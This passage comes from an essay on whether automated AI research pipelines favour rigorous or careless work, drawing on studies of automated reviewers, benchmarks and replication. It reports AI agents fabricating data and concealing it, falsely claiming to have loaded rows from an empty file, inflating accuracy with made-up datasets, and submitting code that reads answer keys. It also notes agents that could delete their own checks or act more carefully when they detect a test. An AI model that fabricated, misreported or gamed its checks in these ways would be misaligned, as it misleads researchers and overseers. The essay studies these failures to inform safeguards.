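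An Automated Reviewer then reads the finished paper, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues also use its scores to compare versions of the whole system, so the scores could determine which pipelines developers keep.

They tested the Automated Reviewer on papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected. For papers from 2025, too recent to be in the model's training data, its success rate, averaged over the accepted and rejected groups, was 66%. Human committees matched each other's decisions equally well in a 2021 experiment at another conference. However, the Automated Reviewer was more likely to err on rejected papers, and the human committees on accepted ones. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. At these rates, it would accept about two thirds of the 2025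 papers, whereas the conference accepted 44%. The comparison also measures only agreement with human reviewers, and a system that imitated them perfectly would miss the same errors they do.

One of the system's papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The researchers chose the system's three submissions themselves, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. They point out that the system would have produced the same papers, among others, without their help. But it might not have been able to identify which ones to submit. Checking the code was the part of the selection that depended most directly on rigor.

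### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score for an idea or run | Apparent novelty, strong results, clear plots | Strong results that come from a mistake |
| Exact check, such as running code or checking a proof | Any violation of a rule that someone has specified | Whether the rule captures what the paper claims |
| Held-out test | Whether a method works on data it was not built with | Unsuitable data, or a winner picked by its test result |
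| Model-written review | Problems visible in the paper | Whatever the paper leaves out |

Exact checks are the hardest to game, but passing one supports only a narrow claim. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that a result accepted by a proof checker or a benchmark can satisfy the stated constraints without explaining anything about the world. Similarly, benchmark results and review scores can show that a pipeline produces research papers in a restricted setting, which is a much weaker claim than saying it makes discoveries in general.

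A held-out test uses data that researchers set aside until the end, so a method cannot succeed by memorizing the answers. The test loses its value if researchers use it to choose between methods. Suppose that 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a pipeline tests each on 500 examples. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 74% by luck. A paper that reports only this winner shows a false gain of four points. With 10,000 examples, the false gain would shrink to about one point.

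Reviews based on the paper alone are the weakest protection. Liu and colleagues note that automated reviewers sometimes accept fabricated papers. Rewording a paper without changing its content can also change its score.

### When the test results decide which study wins

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) examined whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select studies by their test results. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes, so that the models could not have seen it in training. For each of 20 projects, they ranked five candidate studies by how well their methods did on the data used to build and tune those methods. They then reversed the test results, so that the top-ranked candidate got the worst one, and had each system choose again.

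The full figures appear in an earlier version of the study, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Each percentage is based on 200 choices.

| | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate, original test results | 78.5% | 82% |
| Chose the best candidate, reversed test results | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate, original test results | 1% | 0% |
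| Chose the worst candidate, reversed test results | 10% | 49% |

A system that did not use test results would have chosen about the same candidates both times. Both systems give test results to the model that scores the candidates, so developers could remove this bias by withholding those results from the model until the choice is final. The reversal is artificial, since the two kinds of result usually agree. A careful researcher would also suspect an error if the worst method suddenly did best. The experiment clearly shows that test results influence the choice, but not how much this distorts ordinary research.

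Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows more directly how a score can reward bad work. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels without telling the systems, which limited honest accuracy to about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 97% or more. The researchers found that it had used smaller samples of the supplied data or made up new datasets, and that it did not always disclose this in its papers. It had not looked at the test answers. Ranking these 20 runs by accuracy would put the four invalid ones first.

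The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy datasets more often when its instructions listed the best known result for each of the 20 available. With those results listed, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering measures of success.

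### Reports on data that do not exist

Sometimes the only careful response to a task is to stop. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven language models 33 tasks designed to be impossible to complete honestly. In one, the data file contained column headings but no data. The researchers checked each report, and the record of how the agent produced it, against a checklist written in advance.

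They found problems in 34.2% of the 231 runs. This includes 36 runs (15.6%) with outright misconduct, as well as runs that were merely flawed. The figure does not estimate how often automated research goes wrong in ordinary use, because every task was designed as a trap. Results also varied widely by task and model. No model tuned its method on test data or reported only favorable measures in the tasks designed to tempt it. But 95% of runs had problems when the task required a particular tool or procedure. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of 33 tasks, and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

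On the tasks with missing data, Yang and colleagues also compared instructions that forbade the agent to stop or report failure with instructions that lacked this ban. Agents completed the task with invented data in 36 of 63 runs with the ban and 35 of 63 without it. (These counts contradict the paper's statement that every model invented data in all such tasks.) But agents concealed the invention more often with the ban, in 13 runs compared with two. A pipeline that keeps only finished papers could create similar pressure through selection, because an agent that stops instead of inventing data leaves no paper to score.

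Newer agents differ even more from one another. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports integrity failures in 450 of 540 judgments of papers written by AI research agents. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and the work behind it. The code did something different from what the paper described in 52% of code checks, and numbers could not be traced to their source in 38% of traceability checks. Selective reporting was much rarer, at 5%. Mismatches between code and paper are avoidable, since one agent, astra-6, had none, but six of the nine agents had them in 56–84% of checks.

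Longer runs tended to have worse integrity scores, perhaps because harder tasks take longer or because mistakes build up. The judge gave stable verdicts when it reassessed the same work, though a judge can be consistently wrong. Still, a pipeline could check some of these problems almost exactly, for example by comparing the numbers in a paper with the output of the code.

### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

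Mathematics offers an example of selection with an exact check on the main claim. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project (November 2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

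A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, no matter how polished the writing is. If a pipeline keeps only proofs that pass, a careless method can spread only by producing correct proofs.

A checked proof is equally sound no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. In an empirical field, by contrast, readers would worry about a lab that tested 4,000 hypotheses and published only its successes. Even if every hypothesis were false, a false-positive rate of 0.05 would give the lab about 200 positive results.

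Even in mathematics, automated proof checking gives only limited protection against careless work. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and judge whether the result matters. If a paper has no proof code, readers have to find its errors.

### Why the same approach fails for data analysis

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, explain why this kind of checking does not carry over to claims about the world. When an agent writes software, it can run each attempt against tests that reject wrong answers, which narrows the possible solutions. An agent that analyzes a fixed set of health data has no such test. It can change which participants to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and every change gives it another plausible result. To rule out explanations, researchers need new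 measurements from experiments designed to distinguish between them.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower and a p-value of 0.0006. Converted to the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

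These results conflict less than they seem to. The second analysis was less precise, with an interval more than twice as wide as the first. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis did not rule out the effect the first one found. An agent rewarded for finding no effect can succeed by choosing an imprecise analysis, much as labs in the earlier calculation could earn credit for negative results from tiny samples.

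The experiment shows that agents can skew an analysis when asked. It cannot show how often they do so unprompted, because each goal had only one run and the instructions named the desired answer. An example from *SciIntegrity-Bench* is closer to the unprompted case. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate how advertising affected sales at a retailer that set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. Good sales therefore led to more advertising, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The agent mentioned a method that might deal with this in a code comment, but then used a simpler one that did not and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Rerunning the code would reproduce that number without revealing the mistake.

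Fa and Culjak's contrast is sharpest for observational data. Machine-learning research falls in between. Its experiments usually run on a computer, so a pipeline can often repeat them with new random seeds or fresh test data, as long as it doesn't use the new results in the selection. In medicine, a new measurement may require months of work with patients. Fa and Culjak expect the gap to shrink as agents gain control of automated laboratories.

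Until then, Fa and Culjak want every claim based on an agent's analysis of existing data to come with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but an agent can test an analysis as quickly as it can produce one, in minutes. Reviewers could also use agents to try to refute a paper's main claim. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that runs a series of tests designed to refute a hypothesis while limiting the false-positive rate. So far it works only on existing data, and if all the available data share a bias, a false claim may pass every test.

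### Whether complete records make auditing easier

Automated research has one advantage over human research because a pipeline can save every analysis it abandons, which a human lab seldom does. If the records show that an agent tried 20 analyses before reporting one, a reader can apply a standard correction and require a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The vitamin D result, whose p-value was 0.0006, would pass even after 83 attempts. But the correction deals only with luck, so it would not help with the advertising example, where the problem was the method.

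Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help by giving a language model rules for detecting five kinds of flaw, including data leakage, undisclosed changes to datasets and selection by test results. Half of the examples contained the flaw in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% with the logs and code as well. They therefore recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for automated research.

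That difference could greatly affect selection. Suppose one paper in ten is flawed and the auditor is equally accurate on flawed and sound papers. If a pipeline keeps only the papers that pass, the share that are flawed falls from 10% to about 9% when the auditor has only the manuscripts, and to about 2.5% when it also has the records. Even with the records, about two thirds of the papers it rejects would be sound.

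The auditor would probably do worse in practice. Its rules listed the flaws to look for, and Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws themselves, including all cases of data leakage and misuse of metrics. They warn that it may miss unfamiliar or deliberately hidden problems. The language models that Yang and colleagues used to grade their runs never reached 85% accuracy, even with full records and a checklist for each task. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking for teams assessing the reproducibility of social science.

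Logs that the computer creates automatically are better evidence than an agent's account of its own work. In the task with the empty data file, Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. An auditor who trusted that message would think the analysis was normal unless they opened the file.

Even an accurate log covers only the run that someone submits. A developer could run a pipeline ten times on the same question and send a journal only the log of the most impressive run. To prevent this, an outside service would have to register each run before it starts, much as human researchers preregister their studies.

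## Whether automated pipelines make rigor pay

A developer who can measure rigor can keep the most careful pipeline regardless of how much it produces. If developers also reward output, careful pipelines have to compete on output too. The models of human science suggest that careful pipelines would do better if care took little extra time, effort led to better hypotheses, negative results counted, replication caught false findings, and methods changed in small steps. Current evidence does not show that any of these conditions fully holds for automated research.

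### Whether careful testing has become cheap

Automated pipelines make rigor advantageous only partly, mainly in work that a computer can check. Faster research helps careful pipelines only if checking speeds up more than the rest of the work. In the 2016 model, a lab with an effort of 75 spends 1.6 times as long on each study as a lab at the minimum effort. If the careless lab needs 10 hours per study, the careful lab needs 16, with the extra six spent on checks.

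| What AI makes ten times faster | Careless study | Careful study | Careless studies per careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 hours | 16 hours | 1.6 |
| Everything | 1 hour | 1.6 hours | 1.6 |
| Everything except the checks | 1 hour | 7 hours | 7 |
| Only the checks | 10 hours | 10.6 hours | 1.06 |

Scientists' reports point toward the third row. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while for about 25% it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. Someone who saves seven hours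 and spends a quarter of them on checks keeps 5.25, so a colleague who saves the same seven hours but skips the checks gains a third more time. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and it covers scientists who use AI rather than automated pipelines.

Faster writing may also give careless work an advantage in review. In Liu and colleagues' model, careful review became unstable once acceptance-oriented authors raised their output by about 29% while other authors did not. Achim cites estimates that researchers produced 24–89% more manuscripts after adopting language models. But careful authors can adopt language models too, and only the difference between the two groups' gains in output matters.

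Checks that a computer can run are becoming much cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30% of the errors. By July 2026 the best model found 99% of them in a test with one error per paper, and the lowest price of finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year. A computer cannot run the checks that many claims in biology need. To find out what a newly designed protein does, researchers have to make it and test it in a living system.

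Even if checks took no time, that alone would not reward rigor. In the 2016 model, the careless lab produces more mainly because it gets more positive results, rather than because it works faster. In the worked example based on Stewart and Plotkin's model, if effort took no extra time, output would keep rising with effort among labs that are already careful, so selection would push them toward even more care. But their output would never exceed 28 findings per 100 studies, while a lab at the minimum effort would still publish 100.

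### Whether more effort finds truer hypotheses

Whether this condition holds is unknown. The main evidence concerns how plausible scientists find AI-generated hypotheses, not how many turn out to be true.

In the largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models research puzzles from recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate the models' hypotheses. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The closest thing to extra effort in this study was reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their hypotheses were as varied as the human authors', while other models tended to propose hypotheses similar to one another. However, more varied hypotheses are not necessarily more likely to be true.

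A pipeline could instead focus on sorting ideas, but the models that Bao and colleagues tested did this poorly. Their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the experts' ratings. They placed almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts rated weak ideas harshly. These models were from 2025, and current ones may do better. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the experts' preferences matched them more closely than reviewers matched one another. But a pipeline that used this model would select for ideas that scientists find plausible, and scientists gave higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own.

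The results of automated studies give only a rough idea of how many of their hypotheses are true. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents, run by 35 labs, produced 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.05, about 23% of the hypotheses would be true if the studies had a power of 0.8, and about 59% if they had a power of 0.35. Neither figure shows whether agents that worked harder chose better hypotheses.

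If AI makes good ideas available without effort, it could even weaken the incentive for rigor. In the worked example, careful labs lose their local peak in output once a lab that makes no effort picks a true hypothesis more than 10% of the time. A language model that gives everyone plausible hypotheses would raise that rate. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues found in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that 12 leading models tended to converge on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences, so competing pipelines may get much the same ideas without effort. Bao and colleagues' result for reasoning models suggests less convergence, and the difference may come from the models or the tasks.

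Scientists who use AI also seem to move toward well-studied questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.63%, as work moved to areas with plenty of data. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

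Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, and Hao and colleagues' data include AI tools decades older than current language models. But if the same pattern holds for pipelines, selection on output will spread AI methods along with a preference for data-rich questions. That could give everyone a higher share of true hypotheses with no extra effort, and effort collapsed when Stewart and Plotkin simulated a field like that.

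Even if effort does lead to truer hypotheses, that may not keep testing rigorous. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a single trait controls both the quality of hypotheses and the rigor of testing. The AI Scientist generates ideas in one stage and tests them in another, so a developer can weaken the tests without changing the idea generator. In the earlier calculation, a lab that did this roughly quadrupled its output.

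### Whether pipelines keep and use failed runs

This condition is partly met. Pipelines can record failures with almost no extra work, and some use those failures, but the literature they learn from omits many others.

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished once made sense because finding a record of a failed attempt took more work than repeating it. Language models can search such records in seconds, so they are now worth keeping. Lee considers a sound experiment that finds no effect almost always informative, but thinks a botched experiment is worth reporting only if others are likely to make the same mistake.

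Lee presents no new data but cites a study in which data on failed chemical reactions improved a model's predictions. Bisht and colleagues describe a similar 2016 result in which a model trained on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, is more concerned with what pipelines do while those records are missing. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as

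*Δ* = *C* − *T*

where *C* is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful and *T* is the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. Rougher estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

A pipeline may widen this gap if it favors positive evidence when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the result. Chauhan assigns a multiplier to each stage and calls their product the amplification index:

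1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these multipliers based on studies of related biases and did not measure them in a working pipeline. Two lower sets of values give indexes of 1.52 and 1.33. The index cannot fall below 1, because Chauhan defines every multiplier to be at least 1. Chauhan therefore assumes that pipelines do not reduce the bias, although a pipeline that deliberately searched for failed replications might. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) nevertheless cites Chauhan's paper as confirming a bias toward positive findings in current AI scientists.

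The gap also combines two problems, unpublished failures and false findings. If the careless labs at the end of the 2016 model published every result, about 68% of results would be positive although only 10% of the hypotheses were true. The gap would be 0.58 with every failure already published, so publishing failures would not fix it.

There is better evidence that models neglect negative possibilities when they propose ideas. Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the puzzles for which the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model proposed one.

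Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) report in *AutoScientists* that existing agent systems also struggle to keep track of failed directions during long experiments. In their system, agents share their failures with each other. It outperformed earlier agents on a set of biomedical tasks, though it differs from them in other ways too.

Some pipelines do turn failures into papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce machine-learning papers, three of which failed. The fourth tested a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The method did not work, so the system investigated why. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to a conference for AI-written research. The system preserved a useful negative result, but it chose its final question after seeing the data.

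Selection will remove negative evidence if the evaluator gives no credit for it. Chauhan also makes this point, which does not depend on the index. Rewards can change the outcome, at least in the experiment with 936 agents, where agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. But equal credit did not ensure careful work, a result also seen in the models where null results take little effort to produce. Of the 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

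### Whether AI replications are good checks

This condition also partly holds. AI can rerun published analyses on a very large scale, but rerunning an analysis is a weaker check than collecting new data, and copies of one model are not independent of each other.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be a wrong digit in an appendix or an error that changes the conclusion, so the 78% is not a failure rate.

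Other tests measure what current agents can do, but not how often published findings are true. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that they were becoming reliable at running established analyses. The tasks covered only results known to be reproducible. Faisal (2026) describes a harder test in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. Researchers deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers. Claude Opus 5.5, given five hours per paper, wrote code that beat the original in 28 cases (58%). An agent can succeed at this without checking whether the paper's claims were correct.

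*ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to replication with new data. Its 39 tasks from the social and behavioral sciences do not supply the new data, which researchers usually lack too when they set out to replicate a study. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks held out from its training. An automated judge supplied the training scores, so the model may have learned to get high scores from the judge as well as to replicate research.

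The experiment with 936 agents shows that rerunning an analysis does little to establish whether its conclusion would hold up under a different one. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. An editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the same data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

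Strong checks can cost far more than weak ones. The 1,408 reviews for the agents' own journal cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each. Redetermining a protein structure with a new experiment costs about $120,000.

Copies of one model may make the same mistakes. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. In Colquhoun's example, a successful independent replication raises the chance that a positive finding is true from 64% to 97%. If half of the false findings came from an error that the replicating copy also makes, a successful replication would raise that chance to only 73%, and agreement among even hundreds of copies could not raise it above about 78%.

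Using different models should help, though probably not completely. In *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, Torres (2026) describes an AI-run journal that draws its reviewers from different model families where possible. But in Bisht and colleagues' study, models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses, so models from different families may also make similar errors.

In the 2016 model, long delays before replication protected careless labs. Automated pipelines can avoid these delays because a developer can rerun every computational result before counting it. Careless pipelines then have less time to benefit from false findings, provided the rerun can detect the error.

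### Whether safeguards can disappear in one step

Rigor can persist in Stewart and Plotkin's model only if methods change in small steps. Automated pipelines do not meet this condition, because a developer, or an agent that can edit its own code, can delete a check in a single revision.

Small edits to agents' instructions have produced large changes in their behavior. When Yang and colleagues forbade agents to stop or report failure, the agents concealed invented data far more often. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets far more often when Luo and colleagues listed the best known results.

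A few lines of code can matter just as much. In three submissions to the agents' journal, an editor found a program that looked up the answer key, a prompt that revealed the functions the model was supposed to discover, and a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

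Much of a pipeline's rigor may also depend on one removable component. In blinded comparisons with human preprints, AI judges gave the agents' papers higher scores for experimental rigor. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one lab that used a structured replication pipeline. Papers from the other 34 labs did not differ significantly from the human ones. The labs may have differed in other ways, but a developer who removed the replication component could lose most of the benefit.

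These examples show that large steps are possible, but they don't show how often a system that rewrites itself to raise its score would take them. Even a rare step could become likely over many revisions. If each revision has a 1% chance of cutting effort to the minimum, the chance that at least one of 100 revisions does so is 63%. In the worked example, a version with minimal effort would publish almost five times as much as its careful rivals, so a developer who kept whichever version produced most would adopt it immediately. A developer might test 100 revisions in days, while a human lab takes years to train the people who will carry on its methods.

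A large change to a pipeline can also restore rigor. A developer can put a deleted check back in one revision, while a scientific field may need years to change its habits. But selection on output would not favor putting the check back, so someone has to notice the problem and decide to fix it.

A developer can check each new version's false-positive rate by running it on data with no real effect. If the developer randomly shuffles the outcomes in each of 100 datasets, every positive result is false. A pipeline with a false-positive rate of 5% would report about 5 positive results, and one as careless as the labs at the end of the 2016 model would report about 67. In the worked example, excluding labs with a false-positive rate above about 16% was enough to stop careless labs from outproducing careful ones. Researchers cannot easily test a human lab this way each time its methods change.

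An agent might recognize such a test and behave more carefully than usual. The test would also miss the error in the advertising example, where sales influenced the advertising budget, because shuffling the sales figures would remove the pattern that misled the agent.
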